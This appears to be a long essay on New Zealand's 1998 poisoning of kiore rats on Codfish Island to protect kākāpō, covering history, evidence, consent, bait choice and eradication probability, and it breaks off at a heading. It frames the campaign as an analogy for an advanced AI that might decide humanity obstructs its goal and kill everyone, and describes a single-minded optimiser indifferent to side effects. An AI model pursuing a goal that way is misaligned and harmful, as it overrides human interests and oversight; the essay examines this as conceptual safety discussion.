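# The Codfish Island rat eradication as a comparison between human and machine goal-pursuit

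## The island, its rats and its birds

In August 1998 New Zealand's Department of Conservation dropped poison bait from helicopters onto Codfish Island, a small forested island near the country's southern tip, and killed every rat there. The rats were kiore, or Pacific rats (*Rattus exulans*), a species that Polynesian settlers had brought to New Zealand centuries before. The Department did this chiefly for the kākāpō, a flightless parrot with only a few dozen members left. A common worry about advanced artificial intelligence is that it might similarly conclude that humanity stands in the way of its goal and kill everyone.

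### The island

Codfish Island lies three kilometres west of the northern end of Stewart Island, the large island south of New Zealand's South Island. Its Māori name is Whenua Hou, "new land"; Stewart Island's is Rakiura. Published figures for Codfish Island's area disagree. Peter McClelland of the Department of Conservation gives 1,396 hectares in his detailed account of the eradication, published in *Turning the tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a volume of conference papers on removing invasive species. *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)* (Imber, West and Cooper, 2003) gives 1,369, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped, and New Zealand Geographic gives 1,800. McClelland's figure is the safest and rounds to the 1,400 hectares found in most other accounts.

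The island is about five kilometres from north to south and about as wide, according to Peat's *A new land's storied history*. Granite cliffs and boulder beaches make up most of the shore, and the western side is hard to cross on foot. Tall forest of rimu, miro and tōtara covers much of the interior, with wind-cut shrubland and boggy ground higher up. The island gets between 1,500 and 2,000 millimetres of rain a year. The terrain and rain mattered in the 1998 poisoning because the bait had to reach every rat, even on the cliffs, and rain ruins bait.

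Ngāi Tahu's *Celebrating 25 years of Predator Free Whenua Hou* (2024) dates the first occupation of Codfish Island to the 1300s. Ngāi Tahu are the Māori iwi, or tribe, of most of the South Island, and their southern families stopped there on the way to harvest young seabirds ("muttonbirds") on islands further south. In the 1820s European sealers and their Māori wives founded a village at Sealers Bay, the main landing place, and a visiting bishop counted 33 residents in 1844. Nobody farms or settles on the island now. It has been a nature reserve since 1986, landing requires a permit, and the Department of Conservation's *Whenua Hou an inspiration for Rakiura wildlife recovery* (2026) describes it as closed to the public. So in 1998 the Department had no townspeople, pets or livestock to work around, and it could decide who came ashore afterwards.

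### Kiore and kākāpō

Before people came, New Zealand's only land mammals were a few small bats. Kiore arrived with the first Polynesian voyagers in about 1280, according to *Beyond Kapiti* (Broome 2009). They were food as well as stowaways. *Kiore in Māori culture*, a page from the national museum, Te Papa, describes Māori cooking them, preserving them in their own fat and trading them. Early Māori probably took them to Codfish Island, possibly to eat during seabird harvests. McClelland adds that most local Māori regard kiore as a *taonga* (treasure) because they came with the first colonists.

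Kiore did well in New Zealand until Europeans brought larger rats and other predators. Predator Free NZ's *Study looks at kiore when rival rat species absent* reports that these animals outcompeted and ate kiore, which have since disappeared from most of the mainland. Codfish Island was one of the places where kiore still lived without a rival rat.

The Western Australian agriculture department's *Pacific rat animal pest alert* lists seeds, fruit, snails, insects, earthworms, lizards, birds, and birds' eggs and chicks among the foods kiore eat. They forage mostly at night and on the ground, but they also climb. They are poor swimmers, with an average range of 65 metres in New Zealand data, compared with 300 or more for a black rat. Three kilometres of open sea is far beyond that range, so once the island was clear, new kiore could realistically arrive only with people.

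The kākāpō is very poorly equipped to live beside such animals. It is flightless, nocturnal and the world's heaviest parrot, with males reaching four kilograms. *Saving the Kakapo* (Clout and Merton 1998) describes how it breeds. Males gather at traditional display grounds and boom at night to attract females, but take no part in nesting or raising the chicks. The female nests in a natural hollow at ground level, lays one to four eggs, and incubates them for about 30 days. The chicks stay in the nest for roughly another ten weeks, and she leaves them alone for many hours each night while she looks for food. Kākāpō breed only when certain trees fruit heavily, which happens every two to five years.

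Kākāpō could survive any one of these traits alone. Together, they mean that a mammal can walk into the nest and will often find it unguarded at the hour when mammals hunt, and the population then goes years without another chance to breed. Clout and Merton know of no other land bird with the same combination. Because adult kākāpō live for decades, a population can fail to replace itself for a long time before its numbers show it.

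By 1974 no living kākāpō were known. Over the next three years searchers found 18 in Fiordland, in the far south-west of the South Island, all of them male. The species seemed certain to die out until 1977, when a second population was found in the south of Stewart Island. It held perhaps 100 to 200 birds, and in 1980 researchers there saw the first females seen in more than 70 years.

### Weka, possums, kākāpō, kiore

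The 1998 eradication was the third on Codfish Island, and the first two were unrelated to parrots. In the summer of 1934–35 the naturalist Edgar Stead found a colony of Cook's petrel, a small burrowing seabird, which he estimated at 30,000 to 40,000 birds. He also noticed that weka were killing them. The weka is a predatory, ground-living bird of the rail family, native to mainland New Zealand. Te Papa's *Whenua Hou / Codfish Island* (2011) explains that people had introduced it to the island. Blackburn's *The Birdlife of Codfish Island* records weka still preying on nesting seabirds in December 1966, and already discusses the island's value as a sanctuary for rare species.

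By the late 1970s the petrels were nearly gone, and the Wildlife Service, the predecessor of the Department of Conservation, set out to remove the weka and the brushtail possums that people had brought from Australia for their fur. The weka campaign was under way in 1982. McClelland says it finished in 1984. Broome says "by 1985", which fits Imber and colleagues' report that it ended about two and a half years after they began work on the island in 1982. McClelland and Broome both date the possum eradication to 1987, but the Department now gives 1986.

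The weka is the awkward case in this sequence because it is also native to New Zealand. The Wildlife Service removed it from Codfish Island to save native petrels. The objection was only to weka living near those petrels on that island, and nobody concluded that weka were bad and should be removed everywhere.

Meanwhile, cats were killing the kākāpō on Stewart Island. European settlers had introduced cats there more than a century earlier, and the parrots had survived alongside them. Then, in 18 months between 1980 and 1982, researchers found the corpses of 15 kākāpō that cats had killed. By 1981–82, cats were killing radio-tagged adults at a rate of 56 per cent a year. The population fell from about 140 to about 60 in two years. Clout and Merton think the most likely explanation is that one cat, or a few, had learned to hunt kākāpō, because the birds could not have lasted a century at that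 rate of loss and the killing apparently stopped soon after intensive cat control began.

The Wildlife Service decided to move the whole population to islands without cats. The first large group went to Little Barrier Island, in the far north, in 1982. Thirty birds went to Codfish Island, by then clear of weka and almost clear of possums, between 1987 and 1992. One more followed in 1997, a female named Solstice, who was the last kākāpō found on Stewart Island.

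The move protected adult kākāpō, and more than 98 per cent of those on Codfish Island survived each year. Breeding was disappointing, though, for reasons including infertile eggs, failed fruit crops and rats. Only six young had reached independence across all the islands since 1982. In August 1997 the known world population was 54, of which 33 birds, including 14 of the 20 females, lived on Codfish Island.

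Kiore were now the last introduced mammal there. They posed little danger to adult kākāpō but ate eggs and chicks, and the Department decided to remove the rats. It took the kākāpō off the island in 1998, dropped the bait that August, and declared the eradication a success in December 2000.

### Eradication and control

Conservationists distinguish between controlling an unwanted species, which means keeping its numbers low indefinitely, and eradicating it, which means removing every individual from a defined place. Eradication is a different kind of task from control because nearly all of its value depends on removing the last few animals. If a campaign kills 99 per cent of the rats on an island, the survivors need to double their numbers only seven times to restore the population.

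That is why the standard conditions for eradication are so demanding. According to Veitch and Clout, the people in charge must plan properly, commit to finishing, put every animal at risk, remove animals faster than they breed, and prevent new ones from arriving. Most of these conditions are easier to meet on an isolated island. Support from local people is often necessary as well.

Veitch and Clout also argue that eradication, where feasible, is usually more morally acceptable than control. Control requires poisoning, trapping or shooting indefinitely, and may eventually kill far more animals than one short campaign would. They give the example of a small grey squirrel population in Italy, where animal-rights campaigners stopped an eradication. They expect later control to kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have. The argument is sound if the eradication succeeds and the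 species stays away. But a failed attempt kills nearly all the target animals, along with any others that take the bait, and control is still needed afterwards.

Codfish Island had an alternative to immediate eradication. The kākāpō recovery plan for 1996 to 2005 called for staff to control rats around every nest and watch the nests by infra-red video until the rats could be eradicated.

The 1998 eradication eliminated only one population of kiore. Kiore still lived on Stewart Island, three kilometres away, and most local Māori considered that enough to safeguard the species.

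### Goals, limits and side effects

The same few terms can describe both the campaign and a machine's behaviour. They apply to any *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions to bring something about, whether a person, a government department or a computer program.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still want the thing if it stopped being useful. The recovery plan's stated vision was "at least one viable, self-sustaining, unmanaged population of Kakapo" in a protected habitat. A rat-free island was instrumental to that vision. If kiore had turned out to be harmless to everything else on the island, there would have been no case for poisoning them. Restoring the island as a whole was another final goal, and McClelland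 writes that managers asked for the eradication as a step towards it.

A *constraint* is a limit that an agent keeps to even when breaking it would serve the goal better. Codfish Island has its own subspecies of fernbird, a small brown bird of scrub and wetland, and trials had shown that the bait was likely to kill many of them. The Department therefore first cleared the kiore from another island, Putauhinu, moved 21 fernbirds there, and went ahead on Codfish Island only once those birds had bred. If the goal was only to kill rats or protect kākāpō, these steps added expense and delay without advancing it. Taking the kākāpō off the island before the bait drop was a precaution but not a constraint in this sense, because poisoning them would have defeated the purpose. Whether protecting the fernbirds counts as a constraint depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal is to restore all of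 the island's native wildlife, protecting them is part of that goal.

A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes but that its goal does not count as good or bad. After the drops, staff collected a few dead birds for testing. Among them were a morepork (a native owl), a blackbird and a thrush that the poison had probably killed. Staff had not meant to kill these birds. Side effects can also spread through an ecosystem. Imber and colleagues found that Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island bred much less successfully after people exterminated the cats there, because rats took more of the eggs and chicks.

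Finally, a *single-minded optimiser* is an agent that ranks all outcomes by one measure and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such an agent might have charge of Codfish Island, with a measure that gave one point for an island without rats and nothing for any other result. If one plan had a 99.0 per cent chance of success and spared the fernbirds, and another had a 99.1 per cent chance and killed them all (both figures are invented), the agent would choose the second, because its expected score is 0.991 rather than 0.990. The agent need not be hostile to fernbirds to do this, since their survival does not affect its score. Changing the measure to the number of living kākāpō would protect the parrots but not the fernbirds.

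The people who ran the 1998 campaign did not choose in that way, or not entirely. But they deliberately wiped out a whole population of animals, with care and skill, for the sake of something else they wanted. How far does their pursuit of a goal resemble a machine's, and where does it differ?

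## Why people decided to remove the rats

The Department of Conservation wanted to remove kiore to restore Codfish Island, not for the sake of killing them. By 1995 its managers had made clearing the island a high priority, which McClelland attributes to its potential for restoration. No larger island near the South Island or Stewart Island was as easy to restore. The belief that rats were worth removing at all was fairly new, and grew out of a disaster in the 1960s on a different island with a different species of rat.

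### One means, several ends

Published accounts give different reasons for the eradication. Protecting the kākāpō is the best known, but Fischer et al. (2019), writing about a rare diving petrel that breeds on the island, state that people removed predators to restore the island's community of small seabirds. McClelland gives more reasons. He expected trees and shrubs to regenerate once rats stopped eating their seeds and seedlings, and lizards and insects to recover. He thought seabirds might return from neighbouring islands unaided. People could also bring back robins and saddlebacks, two forest birds that rats had probably wiped out there, and use the island as a refuge for species that had never lived on it, such as the flightless Campbell Island teal.

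In 1998 these aims all supported removing the rats, but they could have led to different choices. Someone who cared only about kākāpō might have settled for guarding their nests, which would not have protected petrels or seedlings. The more of the island's plants and animals the Department wanted to restore, the stronger the case for removing every rat.

The campaign was also practice for harder ones. Andy Cox, a Department official, told New Zealand Geographic that each cleared island was a "building block", and he was looking ahead to Campbell Island, which is eight times the size of Codfish.

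National identity is harder to establish as a motive. More than half of New Zealand's endemic bird species have disappeared since people arrived, according to Broome, and saving the rest had become a public cause by the 1990s. Māori ties to the island are much better documented. Tāne Davis, who descends from its nineteenth-century inhabitants and now chairs the Ngāi Tahu committee for the island, told the Department of Conservation that his mother used to say "We are Whenua Hou, Whenua Hou is us." He speaks of a responsibility as *kaitiaki*, or guardians. The Conservation Act 1987 also required the Department to give effect to the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

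### Big South Cape

Big South Cape Island, or Taukihepa, covers about 1,000 hectares off the south-west coast of Stewart Island. Māori families visit each autumn to harvest muttonbirds. In 1961 it had no established rats and still held birds that had vanished almost everywhere else. Two Wildlife Service officers, Brian Bell and Don Merton, surveyed it that year and warned the families about rats on the fishing boats that tied up to the shore. *The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) describes what happened next.

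In early 1964 the families arrived to find that ship rats had eaten their stores and stripped the wallpaper from their huts, as high as they could reach, to get at the paste. The families reported the damage, and people argued about whether to act. Local Māori and two private societies pressed for action, and the societies paid for poison to put around the huts. Sir Robert Falla, who chaired the Nature Conservation Council, was among those who preferred to watch, because they expected the birds and the rats to reach a balance. The Wildlife Service asked government scientists, the National Museum and the universities for help and got none.

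When Bell returned in April 1964, most of the birds had gone from the northern half of the island. A rescue party followed in August and needed rat-free islands to move birds to. It looked at Codfish Island while its naval vessel sheltered there from a storm, but rejected it because of the kiore.

The rescuers moved 36 saddlebacks to two smaller islands, and that population survived. They caught only three snipe, but one escaped and two died in captivity. They also caught nine bush wrens, six of which lived long enough to be released, but the last sighting of a bush wren was in 1972. Nobody tried to save the greater short-tailed bat, because zoologists did not yet recognise it as a separate species. The snipe, the wren and the bat are now extinct.

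The birds of Big South Cape disappeared within a few years of the rats' arrival, while the forest was still standing. Many leading scientists had blamed the decline of New Zealand's birds on habitat loss, and had come to regard introduced mammals as part of the natural system. They could not separate the effects of habitat loss and introduced mammals on the mainland, because people had cleared forest there while cats, stoats and several kinds of rat were spreading.

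At a national symposium on rodents in 1976, many eminent ecologists still did not believe that rats had caused the extinctions. Falla pointed to a single rat trapped on the island in 1955 and suggested a long lag between the rats' arrival and the outbreak. Bell and colleagues reply that visits in 1956 and 1961 found no rats, so the 1955 animal probably belonged to a separate landing that did not establish a population. Their reply is convincing, but Towns (2008), in *Eradications as reverse invasions*, points out that people had also brought weka to the island, and that weka may already have reduced the numbers of some ground-nesting birds.

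The rat invasion of Big South Cape eventually changed policy. *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand* (Russell and Broome, 2016) calls it the event that redefined how the country managed rodents, and ranks it among the events of the 1960s that shaped the country's environmental movement. But the invaders were ship rats, which are larger than kiore and climb better. The invasion proved that rats could wipe out native species, but not that kiore were doing so on Codfish Island.

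### The evidence against kiore

Kiore had lived in New Zealand for centuries, so most of the species they could wipe out quickly had disappeared before anyone could record them. Biologists therefore had to rely on indirect evidence, and *From small Maria to massive Campbell* (Towns and Broome, 2003) collects a good deal of it. Two species of large land snail disappeared from the deposits on one northern island soon after the first rat-gnawed shells appeared. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile found only in New Zealand, had shared 12 islands with kiore at some time in the previous 150 years. By 1989 it was extinct on four of them, and on seven others researchers were catching fewer animals or finding few young.

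Islands with rats may differ from islands without them in other ways, so removing the rats is a better test of their effects. Towns reports that at least 11 species of coastal plant produced significantly more seedlings after kiore were removed from several northern islands. On Coppermine Island, the success rate of little shearwater nests rose from below 10 per cent to above 80 per cent after the kiore were gone. Towns adds that this method probably understates the harm, since a species that has already died out on an island cannot recover when the rats are removed.

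Codfish Island's Cook's petrel colony shrank from more than 20,000 occupied burrows in 1934 to near extinction by 1982. Kiore were present throughout the decline, but Imber and colleagues mainly blame weka. They must be right, because the petrels were still abundant in 1934 after living with kiore for generations.

The evidence that kiore harmed Cook's petrels comes mostly from Hauturu (Little Barrier Island), where Imber and colleagues followed 72 eggs in 1972 and 1973. Kiore took at least 12, and another seven were infertile or had embryos that died. Petrel parents take turns sitting on the egg for about two weeks each, and a hungry bird sometimes leaves before its mate returns. In 1973, parents left about a quarter of the observed eggs unattended in this way, and kiore ate every one, even when the gap lasted only part of a night.

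In some seasons kiore took more than 90 per cent of the eggs and small chicks in Hauturu's high-altitude colonies, according to New Zealand Birds Online's *Cook's petrel*. After the Department cleared the island in 2004, breeding success rose from 5 per cent to 70 per cent in the next season, according to *Cook's petrel remains* in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, though New Zealand Birds Online puts the later figure at 60 per cent. Breeding success on Codfish Island also improved after its rats were gone. These results came too late to inform the 1998 decision, but they support it.

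The evidence that rats harmed kākāpō was direct but limited. Managers knew that kiore ate the eggs and chicks, and they took the threat seriously enough that the recovery plan included an instruction to watch every nest by infra-red video. Rats also raided the stations where staff put out extra food for the parrots, so staff had already set a network of traps around the stations. But only 14 female kākāpō lived on the island, and they bred every few years at most, so there were too few nests to measure precisely how many eggs and chicks the rats ate. With so few birds breeding, the loss of even one chick was serious.

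The evidence is strong that kiore suppressed seabirds, reptiles and plants, but much weaker that they were the main reason for the kākāpō's poor breeding, given the infertile eggs and failed fruit crops. Broome also notes that saddlebacks seem to have coexisted with kiore for several centuries. The Department only needed to show that removing kiore would do enough good to justify the cost and the risk, even if they were not the chief cause of any one species' trouble.

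### Eradication or permanent control

For most of the twentieth century nobody had to choose between the two, because eradication seemed impossible. Participants at the 1976 symposium thought there was only a remote chance of exterminating rats that had invaded an island. Cox recalled that even in the early 1980s his colleagues considered rats "an unbeatable pest", although they knew how to clear an island of deer or possums. By 1998 the Department had eradicated rats from many islands, including one larger than Codfish. People took a rat-free Codfish Island seriously as a goal only once they had the means to achieve it.

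The financial argument for eradication is that it can eventually cost less than continued control. Suppose eradication costs *E* once, control costs *c* every year, and keeping a cleared island free of rats costs *q* every year. Eradication has then paid for itself after *E* / (*c* − *q*) years. Broome estimates that the Codfish campaign cost about NZ$500,000. If control had cost $80,000 a year and quarantine $20,000 (both figures are invented), the campaign would have broken even in a little over eight years.

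By the same formula, eradication never pays for itself if rats can easily swim back, because the yearly cost of keeping them out approaches the yearly cost of control. This is why Towns and Broome favour eradication on islands where reinvasion is unlikely. Three kilometres of sea made Codfish a good candidate, but rats also travel on boats, so quarantine would still cost something every year. The choice was between a large payment followed by small yearly ones and a moderate payment every year indefinitely. McClelland warns that quarantine takes even more dedication than eradication because it goes on indefinitely "with none of the glory".

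Control across the whole island was barely practical. Towns and Broome cite an estimate that poisoning kiore from the ground on Hauturu, which is twice the size of Codfish, would have required 13,552 bait stations, 670 kilometres of new track and the loss of at least 27 hectares of forest. McClelland rejected a ground operation over all of Codfish for similar reasons. Permanent control would therefore have meant protecting a few chosen places, chiefly kākāpō nests, and leaving the rats alone everywhere else.

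Keeping rats off the nests every breeding season would also have conflicted with the recovery plan's vision of an "unmanaged" kākāpō population, because however many parrots there were, they would still have depended on people.

### Permission

The Department managed the island, proposed the project and paid for it from its ordinary budget for island work. An internal review body, the Island Eradication Advisory Group, oversaw the planning. Towns and Broome explain that the licence for brodifacoum, the slow-acting anticoagulant in the bait, allowed only the Department to spread it from the air, and only on islands without livestock. The Resource Management Act 1991, the country's main planning law, also usually applies to such drops because they discharge a contaminant. When it applies, the Department must seek consent, and the public may have a chance to comment.

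Before the Department cleared Kapiti Island, near Wellington, of rats in 1996, some residents, an outdoors club and an environmental group objected. They disliked that the poison was persistent and that dropping it from the air was indiscriminate, and they expected it to kill many weka. The regional council approved the plan on condition that the Department protect and monitor other wildlife.

There is little record of the consents for the Codfish Island eradication. McClelland mentions them only twice, once to say that clearing two smaller islands in 1997 gave his team practice in obtaining consents, and once to thank a colleague for handling the paperwork. He names no council, minister or conditions, and he does not say whether anyone objected. Ministers played a larger part in the later and much more expensive campaign on Campbell Island. Broome reports that some of that team thought their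 real innovation was persuading ministers and officials to fund it.

Ngāi Tahu's support is better documented. Just before the drop, New Zealand Geographic reported that the tribe backed the programme because it was concerned about the native birds of the southern islands, and that some muttonbirding families had asked the Department to clear other islands too. Towns and Broome also record the tribe's support, and the Department now describes the eradication as joint work. McClelland reports that the families who owned Putauhinu, where the fernbirds were later moved, had approached the Department in 1994 about removing the island's kiore, and that local Māori proposed clearing a third island, Rarotoka. None of these accounts describes a vote or a signed agreement over Codfish, so it is unclear how Ngāi Tahu reached its position or whether any members disagreed.

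### The value of kiore

Some Māori had good reason to object to losing kiore. Towns and Broome report that kiore link some tribes to their ancestors and to songs, proverbs and legends. In 1992 the press published calls to stop the campaigns before they drove kiore to extinction, and one magazine article accused the Department of an "ecological fundamentalist attitude" to introduced species.

The usual reply is that the native birds and reptiles kiore eat are also *taonga*, or treasures. Ngāi Tahu's *Restoring the mauri of Rakiura* uses *taoka*, the southern form of the word, for the snipe, wren and bat that are now extinct. The dispute then becomes one about priorities, but it remains unsettled, because a tribe may reasonably put its kiore first on an island where the animals kiore threaten could survive elsewhere.

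A compromise was possible on Codfish Island. Muttonbirders generally saw kiore as a pest to be removed, provided that some islands kept them, and most local Māori thought the kiore on Stewart Island met that condition. Both sides were considering what kiore meant to people, and the rats' suffering seems to have counted for little. Towns and Broome write that the public's ethical objections to rat campaigns have mainly concerned the other animals that the poison might kill.

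Agreement was harder to reach on Hauturu. Ngātiwai, the tribe with historic customary ownership of the island, had to be won over, and Russell and Broome describe "extensive negotiations" before the Department went ahead in 2004. While the Department tried to resolve the conflict, critics attacked it for leaving threatened insects exposed to the rats. Broome puts the campaign's cost at NZ$750,000, of which $200,000 was spent on obtaining consent. The dispute over kiore may not account for all of that $200,000, because preparing an application and defending it at a hearing can occupy lawyers, planners and scientists for weeks, whatever the objection.

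The compromise over Codfish may not last. The Department of Conservation's *Analysis of the target pest species for Predator Free 2050*, written for a national programme to remove introduced predators, recommends acknowledging that some Māori groups treasure kiore in their own areas. But the Department is now also working to eradicate rats from Stewart Island. If it removes the kiore there too, it will destroy the population whose existence made the loss of kiore on Codfish Island acceptable to most local Māori.

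## How the eradication was planned and carried out

The Department of Conservation spent six years preparing to poison the rats on Codfish Island and two days dropping the bait. McClelland managed the project. His team had one chance because moving the kākāpō away and holding other animals in captivity was too big a job to repeat at short notice, and there was no money for an immediate second attempt.

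### Choosing the bait

The bait was a compressed cereal pellet about 12 millimetres across and two grams in weight, containing 20 parts per million of brodifacoum. Larger pellets were available, but the smallest size gave the most pellets for a given weight of bait, and so the best chance that each rat would find one.

Trials began in 1992. Two years later, staff compared how long two kinds of bait, Wanganui No. 7 and Agtech, lasted in the island's weather. Wanganui No. 7 lasted longer, which made it the surer choice for killing rats, but staff chose Agtech because it could withstand at least 15 millimetres of rain and was unlikely to last much beyond a month. In reasonable weather, that was enough to give every rat the minimum of three nights to find it. Bait that lasted longer would have endangered more of the other wildlife. Staff also tested bait as it decayed under cages that kept rats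 out, and found that even mouldy, crumbling pellets held their full dose of poison.

Choosing Agtech meant giving up some of the usual safety margin. McClelland thought that more than 15 millimetres of rain within three nights of the drop could make the operation fail. Heavy rain had already washed out a practice drop of harmless bait on the island in a single night.

The team planned the drop for winter, when natural food was probably scarcest and three years of monthly trapping had shown that rat numbers were lowest. Kiore also do not breed in winter, so few young rats would be left in nests to emerge after the bait had rotted. This reasoning is sensible and winter eradications have a good record, but Towns and Broome point out that nobody has tested kiore eradications in other seasons, because there is no need to take the risk.

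Well into the preparations, the team learned that since late 1996 the manufacturer had been adding Bitrex, a bitter substance that discourages people from eating poison, to the bait. The Department had asked the manufacturer to report any recipe change, but the manufacturer had not reported this one. Company trials suggested that Bitrex might attract some rodents. In one laboratory test, however, 3 of 60 rats did not eat enough of the bitter bait to die, and 12 of 15 kiore from Hauturu ate significantly less of it when they had a choice. Two of four earlier eradication attempts with Bitrex had failed, and the results of the other two were still unknown.

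The laboratory bait had killed 95 per cent of the rats, and American regulators required only 90. That would have been enough to protect a grain store, but on Codfish Island it would have left hundreds of survivors. The evidence against Bitrex was not conclusive. McClelland's team had unknowingly used it on Putauhinu and Rarotoka in 1997 and still killed every rat on both islands. But Bitrex had no benefit on an island closed to the public, so the Department insisted on bait without it. By then the bait's legal registration specified Bitrex, and McClelland does not explain how the Department got round this requirement.

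### Why a slow poison works

Brodifacoum stops blood from clotting by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to recycle vitamin K, which it needs to make several clotting proteins. A poisoned rat seems well at first because it still has clotting proteins in its blood, but it cannot replace them, and within days it starts to bleed internally. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* (Fisher, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports that poisoned rodents generally look ill after three or four days and die six to nine days after they first eat the bait. On Codfish Island, all 13 radio-collared rats were dead within seven days of the first drop.

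The delay is essential because rats learn quickly from illness. If a rat nibbles a fast poison, falls sick and recovers, it connects the sickness with the bait and avoids that bait afterwards. *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3)* calls this "bait shyness" and distinguishes it from the loss of appetite that some poisons cause directly. A rat that eats brodifacoum doesn't feel ill for days, so it keeps eating and swallows a lethal dose, often far more, before it has any reason to avoid the bait.

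Even a small first meal of bait may kill a cautious rat. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, fed measured doses of brodifacoum to kiore on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific. Every rat that received at least 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died. An 80-gram rat would get that dose from 0.8 grams of bait of the strength used on Codfish Island, which is less than half a pellet. An earlier test on another population of kiore found a median lethal dose about five times as high as the Henderson one, but a rat of the same weight would still get that dose from less than one pellet.

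Field trials in the 1980s had also suggested that slow poisons worked better. On Rurima Island in 1983, kiore refused maize treated with 1080, a faster poison. Ian McFadden, who was developing the method, switched to bromadiolone, another slow anticoagulant, and cleared the island. The first bait also contained a dye that may have put the rats off, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the poison's speed.

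Slow poisons can fail too. On Ulva Island, off Stewart Island, people had used brodifacoum bait for routine rat control for more than ten years before an eradication attempt in 1992. Some rats were still alive months after staff laid the new bait, and a few had more brodifacoum in their livers than is usually found in rats it has killed. Staff killed the remaining rats with traps and a different poison. Years of control can leave behind the rats that are hardest to eradicate because they resist or avoid the poison.

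The delay also prolongs the rats' suffering. In a study that Fisher and colleagues describe, rats became less active and lost their appetite four days after eating brodifacoum. A third of them became paralysed before they died, and the partly paralysed rats lay conscious for an average of 11.4 hours. A New Zealand assessment ranked anticoagulants among the pest control methods with the most severe and prolonged effects on animal welfare.

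### Two drops

Staff stored the bait in a pipe-framed tent on the island's coast while they waited for good weather. Damp would have spoiled it, so, according to Broome, "bait minders" camped nearby, kept the tent weathertight in storms and opened its walls on fine days to let out the moisture.

Each helicopter spread bait from a bucket slung underneath it, flying in parallel lines so that each strip overlapped the next by 20 per cent. Satellite navigation guided the pilots and recorded their paths. At least every time they refuelled, the pilots checked a map of the baited ground on a cockpit screen. McClelland could then look for gaps on a printed map and send the pilots back to fill them. The pilots had to switch the recording on and off by hand when the bait started and stopped, so a mistake with the switch could have hidden a gap. Even so, the system was much better than judging the lines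 by eye. Towns and Broome call satellite guidance the most significant recent technical advance, because it lets pilots eliminate unbaited patches where a few animals could survive.

The first drop was on 18 August 1998. The team was not sure that one helicopter could cover the island in a day, so two spread bait while a third carried supplies to a second loading site near the summit. A spare waited on the mainland, about an hour's flight away. At each site the loaders kept 12 open bags on a raised platform to fill buckets quickly. One helicopter turned out to be enough to spread the bait, and the second drop needed only one more to ferry it.

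Rats could live in places that were difficult to bait. The pilots baited the cliffs twice in each drop, because a steep face has much more surface than a map shows. They also baited the offshore islets and rock stacks, where nobody could rule out rats, and the ground around the buildings, where staff had disconnected the rainwater pipes. They left out only one part of the island, a 37-hectare block of fernbird habitat, where staff put bait in stations on the ground instead. The pilots flew two extra strips around its edge to make it harder for rats to cross between the two areas without meeting bait.

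The plan called for eight kilograms of bait per hectare in the first drop and four in the second, with three dry nights after each. But 5 millimetres of rain fell on the first night and another 7.1 on the second day, a total about three millimetres below what the trials had shown the bait could withstand. The team on the island decided to double the second drop to eight kilograms per hectare, and flew it on 27 August. With the extra passes over cliffs and edges, the two drops averaged 9.7 and about 9.4 kilograms per hectare. They used about 26 tonnes of bait, which contained only about half a kilogram of brodifacoum. The pellets lasted longer than the trials had suggested.

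A second drop gives rats that missed the first one, including any young still in the nest, another chance to eat bait. After nine days most of the rats that had eaten the first bait were probably dead, so they could not compete for the second.

### None is a different target from few

Eight kilograms of bait per hectare is about 4,000 pellets, or two for every five square metres. If there were 10,000 rats on the island (an illustrative figure), each drop provided more than 500 pellets per rat. Less than one pellet can kill a rat, but the team used this much bait because it had to kill every rat.

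If each of *N* rats independently has a chance *p* of missing the bait, the chance that all of them die is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 10,000 rats, if *p* is 1 per cent, about 100 rats survive on average and the chance of killing them all is practically nil. If *p* is one in 10,000, one rat survives on average and the chance of killing them all is still only about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, *p* can be no more than about 5 in a million.

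No trial could show that a bait was that good. The deaths of all 13 collared rats were encouraging, but even if one rat in five had been missing the bait, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of all 13 dying. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* was no more than 5 in a million, the team would have had to follow nearly 600,000 rats and see every one die. Since it could not get that confidence from trials, the team had to think of the ways a rat might escape and deal with each of them.

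The number of rats is often uncertain as well. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* describes a campaign on Ilha do Meio, a small Brazilian island where rats had not been counted before. The main island nearby had an estimated 37 rats per hectare, but the team measured about 540 on Ilha do Meio and had to recalculate how much poison to use.

The formula also assumes that rats escape independently, which they do not on a real island. If a pilot leaves a gap in the bait, every rat whose home range lies inside it may survive, and those rats may well be a family. Suppose the 10,000 rats live in 1,000 families of ten, and that a gap spares either a whole family or none of it. A 95 per cent chance of success then allows each family a chance of about 50 in a million of falling in a gap, which is ten times the limit on *p* when rats escape independently.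 But failures are much worse, because a gap leaves males and females living side by side, whereas independent escapes at such a low *p* usually leave one rat, which will die without offspring unless it is a pregnant female.

Some failures affect every rat at once. Heavy rain or a weak batch from the factory could have made the bait ineffective across the whole island. If the chance of such a failure is 10 per cent (again an invented figure), the chance of success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however thickly the pilots spread the bait. This is why the team put so much effort into forecasts, storage and the bait's recipe. A second drop on a different day also helps, because the same storm is unlikely to spoil both.

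Individual animals also differ, and the last survivors are often the ones that a method works on least well. During the earlier weka eradication on Codfish Island, hunters removed more than 3,000 birds over four years, until they could find no sign of any more. They then played recordings of weka calls and found three more birds, all mature, that had survived every method the hunters had recently used.

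An eradication can fail even when it kills almost every rat, as happened on Henderson Island. In August 2011 helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of brodifacoum bait there to kill its kiore. People stayed on the island for three months afterwards and saw no rats, but in March 2012 a visitor saw one. The population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. Amos and colleagues compared the rats' genes before and after the drop and estimated that 60 to 80 had survived. If there were about as many rats before the drop as after the recovery, the bait killed roughly 99.9 per cent of them.

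The genetic evidence ruled out new arrivals from other islands as the cause, and feeding tests found no resistance to the poison. Amos and colleagues suggest that a few rats either did not come across the bait or preferred natural food, a preference that is harder to avoid in the tropics, where the lean season is less pronounced. They also found weak signs of three genetic groups among the later rats, which may reflect separate pockets of survivors. That would fit the idea that rats escape in groups.

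### How the Department learned

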